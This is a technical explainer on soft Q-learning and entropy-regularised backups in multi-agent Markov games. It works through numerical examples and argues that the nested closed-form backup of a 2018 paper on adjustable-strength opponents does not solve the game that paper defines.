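# Soft Q-learning with several learning agents: how log-sum-exp backups and the temperature change the equilibrium

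## The soft value, the softmax policy and games with several learners

Soft Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error using numerical rewards. Ordinary Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to, assuming the agent picks the best action at every later step. Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum over actions with a smoothed maximum, the log-sum-exp, and the resulting agent keeps some randomness in its choices. The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness.

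For one agent in a fixed environment, each temperature has exactly one solution, and a simple algorithm finds it. Much of this no longer holds when several agents learn at once, because each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the others are changing too. If the agents settle at all, they settle on an equilibrium of a game rather than the solution of one optimisation problem.

### One agent and the Bellman backup

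The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

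For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions. To perform a backup is to compute the right-hand side from the current estimates and write the result into the left-hand side. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works a small case. A corridor has three cells, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, entering the last cell pays 1 and ends the task, and γ = 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.18V, because a failed step leaves the agent where it was, and so V = 0.976. The first cell is worth 0.857.

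An agent that does not know P or r can learn from samples. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and moves to s′, tabular Q-learning shifts Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′). Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-function if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the agent can explore in any way, such as acting at random one time in ten, or learn from old logs. This works because the backup uses the highest estimated value in s′, whichever action the agent takes next.

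### The log-sum-exp identity

Fix one state and write Q(a) for the action values there. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how random it is: 0 for a policy that always plays the same action, log|A| for a uniform policy over |A| actions. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of τ times its entropy on top of its expected value. The most it can then obtain is

max over π of { E_π[Q] + τH(π) } = τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ).

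The right-hand side is the soft value, V for short. Exactly one policy attains it, the softmax policy p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ).

The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms in the definition of p gives Q(a) = V + τ log p(a) for every action. Substituting this into the objective, for an arbitrary policy π, gives

E_π[Q] + τH(π) = V + τ Σ π(a) log p(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a) = V − τ KL(π‖p).

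KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So no policy does better than V, only p reaches it, and any other policy π falls short by exactly τ KL(π‖p). Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, use the same decomposition to prove that switching to the softmax policy never lowers an agent's soft values.

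With three actions, Q = (1, 0.5, 0) and τ = 1, the exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1. They sum to 5.367, and the logarithm of that sum is the soft value, 1.680. The softmax policy is (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). Its average Q is 0.660 and its entropy is 1.020, which add up to the soft value. Always playing the best action would give 1 with no entropy bonus, which is 0.680 less than the soft value. A uniform policy would give 0.5 + 1.099 = 1.599, much more than always playing the best action.

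| τ | Softmax policy | Average Q | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) | 0.997 | 0.041 | 1.0007 |
| 1 | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 0.660 | 1.020 | 1.680 |
| 10 | (0.350, 0.333, 0.317) | 0.517 | 1.098 | 11.494 |

The soft value never falls below the maximum, and it exceeds it by a limited amount:

max Q ≤ τ log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) ≤ max Q + τ log|A|.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) gives a short proof of both bounds. The sum contains exp(max Q/τ), and none of its |A| terms is larger, so the sum is at least exp(max Q/τ) and at most |A| exp(max Q/τ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives the bounds. The soft value equals the upper bound when all actions tie, and approaches the lower bound when one action's Q-value exceeds all the others by many multiples of τ.

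As τ falls to 0, the soft value tends to the maximum action value, and the softmax policy puts all its weight on the best action, or splits it evenly among the best actions if several tie. As τ grows, the policy tends to uniform play and the soft value grows without bound, because the bonus grows like τ log|A|. This is why the soft value in the last row of the table is 11.494, even though no action is worth more than 1.

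The softmax policy can also arise from adding noise to the Q-values. Gao and Pavel recall that if an agent adds independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to each Q(a) and picks the action with the highest total, it chooses each action with exactly the softmax probability. An observer could not tell this agent from one that values entropy by watching their choices. Gao and Pavel also warn that some writers use "softmax" for the policy and others for the log-sum-exp. The term is sometimes also used for the average of Q under the softmax policy (0.660 in the example), which behaves quite differently from the soft value in a backup.

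### A reference policy in place of entropy

A more general version penalises distance from a chosen reference policy ρ instead of rewarding randomness. The agent maximises E_π[Q] − τ KL(π‖ρ). The proof above still works if we replace exp(Q(a)/τ) with ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), so the best policy plays a in proportion to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) and the value is τ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). At high temperatures the agent stays close to ρ, and at low temperatures it mostly plays the actions with the highest Q among those to which ρ gives positive probability.

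The reference can matter a good deal in between. With Q = (1, 0.5, 0), τ = 1 and ρ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the best policy is (0.220, 0.133, 0.647). This policy chooses the worst action nearly two thirds of the time because that action has probability 0.8 under the reference.

With a uniform reference, KL(π‖ρ) equals log|A| − H(π), so the policy is the ordinary softmax and the value is τ log|A| lower than the soft value. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) calls this shifted log-sum-exp mellowmax. It lies between the mean of the action values and their maximum. In the example, it is 0.891 at τ = 0.1 and 0.582 at τ = 1, and it approaches the mean of 0.5 as τ grows.

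### Why the soft backup has a single fixed point

Putting the soft value where the Bellman equation has its maximum gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ).

Each next state now contributes the expected reward plus the entropy bonus that the agent will collect there and, through the recursion, in every later state.

This equation has exactly one solution, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting point. If two Q-functions differ by at most ε in every entry, their soft values also differ by at most ε in every state, because the log-sum-exp increases in each argument and adding ε to every argument adds exactly ε to the result. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so after one backup the two functions differ by at most γε. The backup is therefore a γ-contraction. With γ = 0.9, 44 backups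 shrink any initial difference to less than 1% of its size.

In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) prove the contraction for the KL version and extend it to learning from samples. For a fixed temperature, their update converges with probability 1 if the noise is bounded, the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often.

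The contraction depends on including the bonus in the backup. Backing up only the average of Q under the softmax policy loses the guarantee. At τ = 1, raising the values from (2, 0) to (3, 0) increases the softmax average from 1.762 to 2.858, a change of 1.096, while the soft value increases by only 0.922. When γ is close to 1, a change greater than 1 is enough to break the contraction. Asadi and Littman built a single-agent decision process with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 in which the softmax-average backup has two distinct fixed points over a range of temperatures. They then ran SARSA, which backs up the value of the action the agent actually takes next, on this process with a softmax policy at τ ≈ 0.06. The estimates bounced between the two fixed points and never settled.

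An agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus does not maximise reward alone, so it can earn less reward than the optimal policy. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) show that the softmax solution loses at most τ log|A| / (1 − γ) against the optimal policy when both are measured without the entropy bonus. For three actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.1, or roughly one reward of size 1. The actual loss is often much smaller than this worst case. But because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), the loss from a temperature that looks negligible in a single decision can add up over a long horizon.

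### Exploring softly and backing up softly

Many Q-learning programs choose actions with a softmax but still use the hard maximum in the backup. This is softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration, not soft Q-learning. The values still converge to the optimal Q-function, because the Q-learning target does not depend on how the agent explores, and the softmax only adds noise to the choice of action. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, the objectives differ in that Boltzmann exploration accounts for entropy only at the current step, while soft Q-learning also steers the agent towards states where it will have high entropy later.

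A small example shows the gap. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room with a single action, which pays 1, and the right door leads to a room with three actions, each paying 0.9. The episode ends after the agent acts in the room. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5.

- With the hard-max backup the doors are worth 0.9 and 0.81, and a softmax over these values goes left 54 per cent of the time.
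- With the soft backup the right-hand room is worth 0.9 + 0.5 log 3 = 1.449, or 1.304 after discounting, and the agent goes right 69 per cent of the time.

Nothing behind the right door pays better. The agent prefers it because three equal actions leave room to randomise.

A uniform reference policy removes this attraction. The KL penalty for playing the three actions evenly is zero, so the right-hand room is worth 0.9 again and the agent goes left 54 per cent of the time. The usual claim that a uniform reference equals an entropy bonus up to a constant therefore requires that every state offers the same number of actions and that no branch ends early. If the process never ends and every state has |A| actions, the two Q-functions differ by γτ log|A| / (1 − γ) in every entry and the policies are identical. In a problem with only one decision, softmax exploration and soft Q-learning also give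 the same policy, since there is no later entropy to collect.

### Where the method came from

The recursion was first used to describe behaviour rather than to produce it. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) wanted to infer what a decision-maker values from a record of its actions. Usually no optimal policy reproduces such a record exactly, but many random policies do. They chose the most random policy consistent with the record, subject to the condition that later events cannot influence earlier actions. This policy is a softmax over values that obey V = log Σ exp Q. They noted that replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives ordinary value iteration, the repeated application of the Bellman backup.

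Fox and colleagues used a soft backup to reduce the bias that noise causes in Q-learning. Early in training the Q-estimates are rough, so the maximum tends to select an action whose value is overestimated, and the backup passes the error on to other states. Their algorithm, G-learning, starts with a heavy penalty for leaving a simple reference policy and relaxes it as data accumulate. In their experiments τ fell in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the updates. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, argue that the overestimation can get worse as the number of agents grows. G-learning's remedy depends on using the KL version with a proper reference distribution, because the plain soft value is never smaller than the maximum and so cannot correct an upward bias by itself.

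Haarnoja and colleagues adapted soft Q-learning to deep networks and continuous actions, where the sum becomes an integral and sampling an action from the softmax policy is hard. They trained a second network to produce approximate samples and tested the method on simulated swimming and walking robots. Geist and colleagues then placed all of this in one framework by subtracting a strongly convex function Ω(π) from the expected value. The backup becomes the convex conjugate of Ω, which is the largest value of E_π[Q] − Ω(π) over policies. Negative entropy gives the log-sum-exp, other choices of Ω give other smoothed maxima, and the contraction holds for every such choice. More recent work, such as *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), builds on this framework for agents that cannot see the full state.

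### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to n agents. In each state s, every agent i picks an action a_i from its own set. The state and the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) determine each agent's own reward r_i(s,a) and the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of the next state. Each agent draws its action independently from its own policy π_i. Agent i's value V_i(s) is its expected discounted reward from s onwards, which depends on the profile of policies (π_1, …, π_n). A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state and a single step is a normal-form game, which can be written as a table of payoffs.

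A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In a Markov game, this is usually required to hold from every state s, meaning that no agent i can increase V_i(s) by changing only its own policy. Such a profile always exists when states and actions are finite and agents may randomise, and there may be several.

In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and a player who alone switches to cooperation there drops from 1 to 0. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperation is worth 3q to the first player and defection is worth 1 + 4q. At q = 0.25 the two values are 0.75 and 2, and at q = 1 they are 3 and 5. The first player's Q-values change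 even though the payoff table is fixed, because they are averages over the other player's actions.

In this game defection is the better action whatever q is, but in many other games the better action depends on what the partner does. Suppose two agents each score 1 if they choose the same of two options, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who plays A with probability 0.6, option A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4. If that probability drifts to 0.4, the two values swap. A learner that follows the hard maximum then switches from always playing A to always playing B, and the partner, if it is learning too, has to respond to the switch. A softmax learner changes its policy less. Its probability of playing A falls from 0.88 to 0.12 at τ = 0.1, and only from 0.55 to 0.45 at τ = 1.

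All the single-agent guarantees above assume fixed P and r. If the other agents freeze their policies, agent i can average over their actions and faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which soft Q-learning converges to a single softmax reply. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this justifies treating other agents as part of the environment only when their policies are frozen, not when all the agents are changing during training. Each time the others update, agent i faces a new decision process with a new fixed point. Each backup is a γ-contraction, but successive backups contract towards different fixed points, so the sequence need not converge. Stored transitions also become outdated because they reflect the other agents' earlier policies.

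Ziebart and colleagues encountered this difficulty in 2010 in a Markov game where agents take turns. Given the other agents' policies, finding one agent's maximum-entropy policy reduced to the single-agent problem. Maximising the entropy of all the agents jointly either led to a non-convex problem or required assuming that everyone shares one utility function. They instead updated one agent at a time and accepted that the result might not be optimal. If this process converges, with every agent playing the softmax reply to the others, the profile is a logit equilibrium, which is generally not a Nash equilibrium. The backup is also not fully specified with several agents, because Q depends on a joint action, of which each agent controls only one component, and the log-sum-exp needs a definite set of actions to sum over.

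## Whose actions go inside the log-sum-exp

In a Markov game with two agents, the first agent's backup has the same outer form as in the single-agent case:

Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′),

where a is its own action and b is the other agent's. The open question is how to get V(s′), a single number, from a whole table of values Q(s′,a′,b′). Researchers have put a log-sum-exp there in three different ways, which generally lead to different policies. The formulas below leave out the state and write Q(a,b) for the table. With more than two agents, b stands for the actions of all the others together.

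### Three backups

The joint backup sums over every pair of actions:

V = τ log Σ exp(Q(a,b)/τ), with the sum over all a and b.

This calculation is right if one controller chooses for both agents. The game is then an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are pairs, and the single-agent contraction argument still applies. Garrido-Merchán points out that in a game with common payoffs, the calculation is correct for a central planner but not for independent learners. It preserves the best achievable value but discards information about which of several equally good pairs each agent will aim for on its own.

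The nested backup works in two steps:

Q₁(a) = τ₂ log Σ exp(Q(a,b)/τ₂), with the sum over b, and then V = τ₁ log Σ exp(Q₁(a)/τ₁), with the sum over a.

The nested backup fits when the other agent sees a before choosing b, because the inner log-sum-exp is computed separately for each a. A positive τ₂ describes a partner who wants Q to be high. A negative τ₂ turns the inner log-sum-exp into a smoothed minimum, which describes an adversary. If τ₁ and τ₂ are equal and positive, the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, and the nested value equals the joint value.

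The averaged backup takes the other agent's current policy π₂ as given:

Q̄(a) = Σ π₂(b) Q(a,b), and then V = τ log Σ exp(Q̄(a)/τ), with the sum over a only.

Here neither agent sees or controls the other's action, as in simultaneous-move games. A program can compute the joint and nested values from the Q-table alone, which probably explains much of their appeal. The averaged value is harder to compute because it also depends on π₂, which keeps changing while the other agent learns.

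### The matching game at τ = 0.5

In the earlier game, two agents each score 1 for choosing the same option, A or B. At τ = 0.5, each match contributes exp(2) = 7.389 to the joint sum and each mismatch contributes 1. The four terms add up to 16.778, so the joint soft value is 0.5 × 2.820 = 1.410. Under the joint softmax, AA and BB have probability 0.440 each, and AB and BA have probability 0.060 each, so the agents match with probability 0.881.

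Under the joint softmax, each agent plays A half the time. If the agents instead choose separately, each drawing from that marginal distribution, they match only half the time. The averaged backup gives the same behaviour, because against a partner who plays A half the time, both actions are worth 0.5 and the softmax reply is again an even split. This is the only logit equilibrium at this temperature, but others appear once τ falls below 0.5.

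| Backup | Soft value | Each agent's probability of A | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one controller draws the pair | 1.410 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| Nested, τ₁ = τ₂ = 0.5, agents draw separately | 1.410 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged, agents draw separately | 0.847 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint softmax correlates the agents' actions. The second agent chooses A with probability 0.881 if the first agent chooses A, and with probability 0.119 if the first agent chooses B. Independent agents have to use the same probability in both cases. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a product of independent policies cannot represent every distribution over joint actions. It lets some agents condition on the actions of others, in a fixed order, so that the chain rule of probability can rebuild the joint distribution. Agents could also reproduce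 the joint distribution by sharing a random number. The nested row of the table shows the result when agents learn with a joint value but act alone, without either method. Their value estimate includes coordination that they cannot carry out.

Independent agents can still match often if they both favour the same option. If both play A with probability 0.936, they match with probability 0.881, the same as under the joint softmax. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves more generally that for any joint policy with dependence between the agents, some independent joint policy has the same value. In the matching game, this holds for expected reward but not for reward plus entropy, because favouring A lowers the policies' entropy. Softmax agents at τ = 0.5 also would not stay at 0.936. The softmax reply to a partner at 0.936 plays A with probability 0.851, and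 each further reply lowers that probability until both agents approach an even split.

Adding agents makes the mismatch worse when they behave alike. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) considers tasks in which exactly K agents must act, or exactly one must commit, and proves that independent greedy choices can miss the best joint action even when the central value function correctly identifies it. For example, if two agents each act independently with probability p, the probability that exactly one acts is 2p(1−p), which is at most one half. Fixed roles would solve this small case, but the joint value does not determine which agent should take which role.

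Suppose the agents share a reward, and the team maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy of the pair of actions. By the identity for one agent, any joint policy π falls short of the soft value by exactly τ KL(π‖p), where p is the joint softmax. The best independent policies are therefore those whose product is closest to p in this KL divergence. *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (2008) identifies this with the mean-field approximation of statistical physics, which replaces interacting particles with independent ones. In the matching game the closest product is the even split. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.193, which is 0.217 below the soft value because the agents choose their actions independently.

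If one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs fixed, the team objective reduces to that agent's averaged values plus its own entropy bonus, and its best policy is the softmax over those averages. The averaged backup is therefore the right one for a team of separate agents. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the corresponding result that, in cooperative Markov games, every policy has the Boltzmann form if no agent can raise the shared entropy-regularised objective by changing its own policy.

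### An opponent with an adjustable temperature

The best-known use of the nested backup comes from video games. A computer opponent that never makes a mistake soon bores a human player, and Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, wanted a way to adjust its strength. They gave the two sides, the player and the opponent, a temperature each and a reference policy each, and defined one value for both:

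V = E[ Σ γ^t ( r − τ_pl log(π_pl/ρ_pl) − τ_op log(π_op/ρ_op) ) ].

The player always maximises V, while the single parameter τ_op sets the opponent's behaviour, from fully hostile through random to fully cooperative. If τ_op is positive, the opponent also maximises V, and the game is a team game. If it is negative, the opponent minimises V, and because the last term has changed sign, the opponent is still penalised for leaving its reference policy. As τ_op approaches 0 from below, with τ_pl also near 0, the game becomes an ordinary zero-sum game. As it approaches 0 from above, the opponent becomes fully cooperative. When τ_op is very large in magnitude, the opponent plays its reference policy, which is uniform in all the paper's experiments.

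They then prove that the value is well defined. When τ_op is negative and τ_pl is positive, the one-step objective is concave in the player's policy and convex in the opponent's, so the minimax theorem applies and the order of optimisation doesn't matter. When τ_op is positive, both sides maximise, and two maximisations give the same result in either order. The resulting backup is a γ-contraction, so repeated backups converge to the same unique value function whichever side optimises first.

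To compute the policies, Grau-Moya and colleagues use closed forms. The player first evaluates each of its actions by

Q_pl(a) = τ_op log Σ ρ_op(b) exp(Q(a,b)/τ_op), with the sum over b,

and then plays a in proportion to ρ_pl(a) exp(Q_pl(a)/τ_pl). The value of the state is τ_pl log Σ ρ_pl(a) exp(Q_pl(a)/τ_pl). The opponent's formulas are the same with the roles exchanged. This is the nested backup with reference policies. Their learning algorithm moves Q(s,a,b) towards r + γV(s′) after each observed transition, with V(s′) calculated from the player's side.

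The first experiment used a grid of 5 × 6 cells. Each agent could move in four directions or pick up an object. The player received a reward of −0.02 for every move and 1 for picking up the object in one cell. The agents could block each other by heading for the same cell or for one that the other occupied. Moves were deterministic, so a perfect adversary could always keep the player from the object. The learning rate was 0.5. The experimenters set the player to τ_pl = 0.05 and varied the opponent from τ_op = −0.05 through random play to τ_op = 0.05, then repeated the runs with τ_pl = 0.2. The player earned more reward as the opponent became less hostile, and slightly less overall at the higher temperature.

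The opponent's temperature is usually unknown, so the player estimates it by maximum likelihood from the opponent's moves. In experiments with τ_pl = 0.1 and a hidden τ_op of 0.2 or −0.1, the estimates reached the true value from three different starting points. The estimator's average regret goes to zero against a fixed opponent, but may not against one that keeps changing.

The second experiment used Pong, with a 13-dimensional state and nine actions per side. The reward was 1 when the player scored and −1 when the opponent did. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units produced all 81 values of Q(a,b) at once. A player at τ_pl = 0.05 lost on average to an opponent at τ_op = −0.02 and did well against weak or cooperative opponents. To balance the game, the player set its inverse temperature 1/τ_pl to the estimated 1/|τ_op| plus a margin. With the margin near zero, the two sides scored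 about equally.

These results show that the two temperatures control difficulty, as intended. But neither experiment compares the learned policies with an independently computed solution, so the results don't establish that the policies solve the game Grau-Moya and colleagues defined. A small game is simple enough to make that comparison by hand.

### Testing the closed form on a two-by-two game

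Let the player choose a row and the opponent a column, with these payoffs to the player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each side plays its first action with probability 0.4, and the game is worth 0.2 to the player. We now set τ_pl = 1 and τ_op = −1 and use uniform reference policies.

From the player's side, the inner step gives

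- row 1: −log(½e^(−2) + ½e^1) = −log 1.427 = −0.355
- row 2: −log(½e^1 + ½e^(−1)) = −log 1.543 = −0.434

and the outer step gives V = log(½e^(−0.355) + ½e^(−0.434)) = −0.394.

From the opponent's side, the inner step gives

- column 1: log(½e^2 + ½e^(−1)) = log 3.878 = 1.355
- column 2: log(½e^(−1) + ½e^1) = log 1.543 = 0.434

and the outer step gives V = −log(½e^(−1.355) + ½e^(−0.434)) = 0.792.

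According to the unique-value theorem these two numbers should be equal. The true regularised value is 0.220 and lies between them. Lower temperatures do not help:

| Temperature (size, both sides) | Nested, player's side | True regularised value | Nested, opponent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.394 | 0.220 | 0.792 |
| 0.5 | −0.659 | 0.207 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | −0.931 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| limit at 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |

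The error is in the order of minimising and averaging. Once the player has fixed a policy π_pl, the opponent has to choose a single policy π_op to use against both rows, so the correct calculation averages over the rows and then minimises over π_op. The appendix of the 2018 paper instead solves the opponent's problem separately for each row, inside the average. The opponent in that calculation plays column 1 with probability 0.047 against row 1 and 0.881 against row 2, which is possible only if the opponent has already seen the row. In the calculation from the opponent's side, the same step lets the player see the column.

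Extra information can only help the opponent, so the figure from the player's side is never above the true value. By the same reasoning, the figure from the opponent's side is never below it. In the limit, the two figures become the values of the game without randomisation. A player who must reveal a row first can guarantee only −1, and an opponent who must reveal a column first cannot hold the player below 1.

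The theorem is correct for the maximum and minimum over two independent policies, and its minimax argument is sound, but the closed forms solve a different problem. Each nested backup is also a γ-contraction, so a learner that uses it converges and its Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the backup equation) shrinks to zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues plot that error falling during training, but it would fall whichever problem the backup solved. If the players repeat the test game forever with γ = 0.9, each value in the first row of the table is multiplied by ten, and the two sides' estimates are then −3.9 and 7.9, while the true value is 2.2.

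The policies are wrong too. At temperature 0.1, the player's formula gives an even split between the rows, and the opponent's formula gives column 2 almost every time. A player who noticed this would always choose row 2 and earn about 1 per round, five times the value of the game. Lowering the temperature makes the opponent more predictable in this game, even though the Nash equilibrium requires it to mix.

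For a positive τ_op, comparing the values computed from each agent's side may not reveal the problem. In the matching game with both temperatures at 0.5 and uniform references, the nested formula gives 0.717 from either side because it reduces to the joint backup, but independent agents can reach only 0.5. The formula is exact when Q(a,b) is the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b, since the other agent's best reply is then the same for every a. In a grid-world, the error should therefore be concentrated in states where the agents can block each other, and blocking is what the experiment was meant to study.

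Later papers touched on the issue without identifying it. Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, reuse the nested formula. They attribute its distance from Nash equilibrium to the fixed temperature, but the last row of the table shows that a gap remains as the temperature goes to zero. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, cite the 2018 paper and derive a different formula without mentioning the difference.

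### The solution when both sides move at once

Savas and colleagues study the zero-sum game in which each side gets an entropy bonus, with positive temperatures τ₁ for the maximiser and τ₂ for the minimiser. For a single round they show that the maximiser's policy p solves

max over p of { τ₁H(p) − τ₂ log Σ exp(−Σ p(a)Q(a,b)/τ₂) },

where the outer sum runs over b and the inner one over a. The minimiser then plays b in proportion to exp(−Σ p(a)Q(a,b)/τ₂). The log-sum-exp now wraps an average over the maximiser's policy, so the minimiser replies to p as a whole and never to a particular a.

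For a fixed p, the minimiser faces a single-agent problem with payoffs −Σ p(a)Q(a,b) and an entropy bonus, and the log-sum-exp identity gives the minimiser's best value. Substituting that value back leaves a problem in p alone. Its objective is strictly concave, so there is exactly one solution, which standard convex optimisation software can find.

In the test game, with p for the probability of row 1 and both temperatures at 1, column 1 pays the player 3p − 1 on average and column 2 pays 1 − 2p. The objective becomes

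H(p) − log( e^(1−3p) + e^(2p−1) ).

The Nash strategy p = 0.4 scores 0.180 and p = 0.5 scores 0.219. The maximum is 0.220 at p = 0.489, where the opponent replies by playing column 1 with probability 0.391. From the Nash equilibrium, the player moves most of the way to an even split. The opponent moves slightly away from an even split, from 0.4 to 0.391, because column 1 is worse for it when the player chooses row 1 more often, and this outweighs its entropy bonus. Grau-Moya and colleagues' objective has the same solution here, because both sides have two actions and equal temperatures, and the constants that separate entropy from KL divergence cancel.

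Equivalently, each side's policy is a softmax of its average payoffs against the other side's policy. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses this form for equal temperatures and takes logarithms to make the equations linear in the payoffs, which helps in inferring payoffs from observed play. The form also provides a quick check on the numbers, since the log-odds of row 1 should equal the difference between the two rows' average payoffs divided by τ. Here log(0.489/0.511) and 5 × 0.391 − 2 are both about −0.045. However, each equation contains the other side's unknown policy, so there is no closed form for an algorithm to evaluate. Savas and colleagues recommend the convex program for that reason. It also works when the temperatures differ, and even when one side has temperature zero, although the solution may then not be unique.

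For longer games they replace the payoff table with the reward plus the expected value of the next state, and solve one convex program per state at each step. They work backwards from the end when the number of stages is fixed, and iterate when rewards are discounted. The discounted backup is a γ-contraction for the same reason as with one agent. They also prove that when the number of stages is fixed, neither side gains by remembering the history of play. Their method is the averaged backup with both policies solved for at once, so it keeps a unique fixed point. It requires solving an optimisation problem at every state, whereas the nested formula needs only a sum.

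Their example is a pursuit on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and γ = 0.8. The first player tries to reach a goal cell before the second catches it. On the map that both players use for planning, the first player's Nash strategy wins with certainty. The experimenters then added a wall the players did not know about, directly between the first player and the goal, and the Nash strategy never won. They tried nine softened strategies with temperatures from 0.5 down to 0.1, each against an opponent following its Nash strategy. At τ ≈ 0.17, the first player won about 20% of the time with the added wall, but about 15% less often than the Nash strategy when the map was right. With the extra wall in a different cell, it won about 80% of the time. Temperatures above 0.25 did worse because the player moved too randomly. The example uses one hand-made map and two changes to it, so the best temperature has no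 wider significance.

### Where the nested form belongs

The nested backup is correct if the second mover sees the first mover's action. In the test game at temperature 1, the value is −0.394 when the player must show its row first and 0.792 when the opponent must show its column first. Ortega (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, built a theory of decision trees on this nested structure. Each node has its own resource parameter, which acts as an inverse temperature, and particular settings recover the classical rules, including minimax for an adversary and expected value for chance events. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out the two-step cases. An environment node with a small negative temperature gives nearly the worst outcome, one with a very large temperature gives the average, and one with a moderate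 positive temperature describes an agent who expects to be lucky.

Some researchers also nest on purpose in games with simultaneous moves, as a model of how others will react. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that one can always write a joint policy as π(a) π(b|a). In their method, called PR2, each agent learns its own policy and a model of the other agents' response to each of its possible actions. They choose the model by matching the distribution of whole trajectories to one that favours high reward for the agent. With τ = 1 this gives

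Q(a) = log Σ exp(Q(a,b)) and ρ(b|a) = exp(Q(a,b) − Q(a)),

with the sum over b and an integral in its place for continuous actions. The first formula is the inner half of the nested backup. For the outer half PR2 takes an average over the agent's own policy. Wen and colleagues prove that the backup is a contraction for symmetric games with a single equilibrium, provided that it is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. The matching game meets neither condition for uniqueness nor the spirit of the result, since it has two equally good equilibria.

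The response model uses the agent's own Q-values, so it gives most weight to replies that are good for the agent. This makes sense when everyone shares a reward, but in a zero-sum game those replies are the worst ones for the opponent choosing them.

In the first of three sets of experiments by Wen and colleagues, two agents played a repeated two-by-two game whose only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose each action half the time. Plain gradient ascent circled this equilibrium, while PR2 settled on it. The same even split is the game's logit equilibrium at every temperature, so the result does not separate the effects of recursive reasoning and smoothing. In the second test, two agents with continuous actions and a shared reward started between a wide local peak worth 0 and a narrow one worth 10. PR2 reached the higher peak. The other methods ended on the lower one, except for a soft Q-learning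 method with a joint value, which occasionally reached the higher peak. Optimism about the partner helps here because moving towards the narrow peak raises the reward only if the partner moves too.

The last test used simulated tasks with several moving agents. PR2 scored highest on the cooperative task. On the competitive tasks it beat every baseline except MADDPG, a method in which a central network receives all the agents' policies during training. It did especially badly on a task that required deceiving an adversary. Wen and colleagues attribute PR2's weaker results to the extra information available to MADDPG's central network. PR2's built-in assumption that opponents respond helpfully may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

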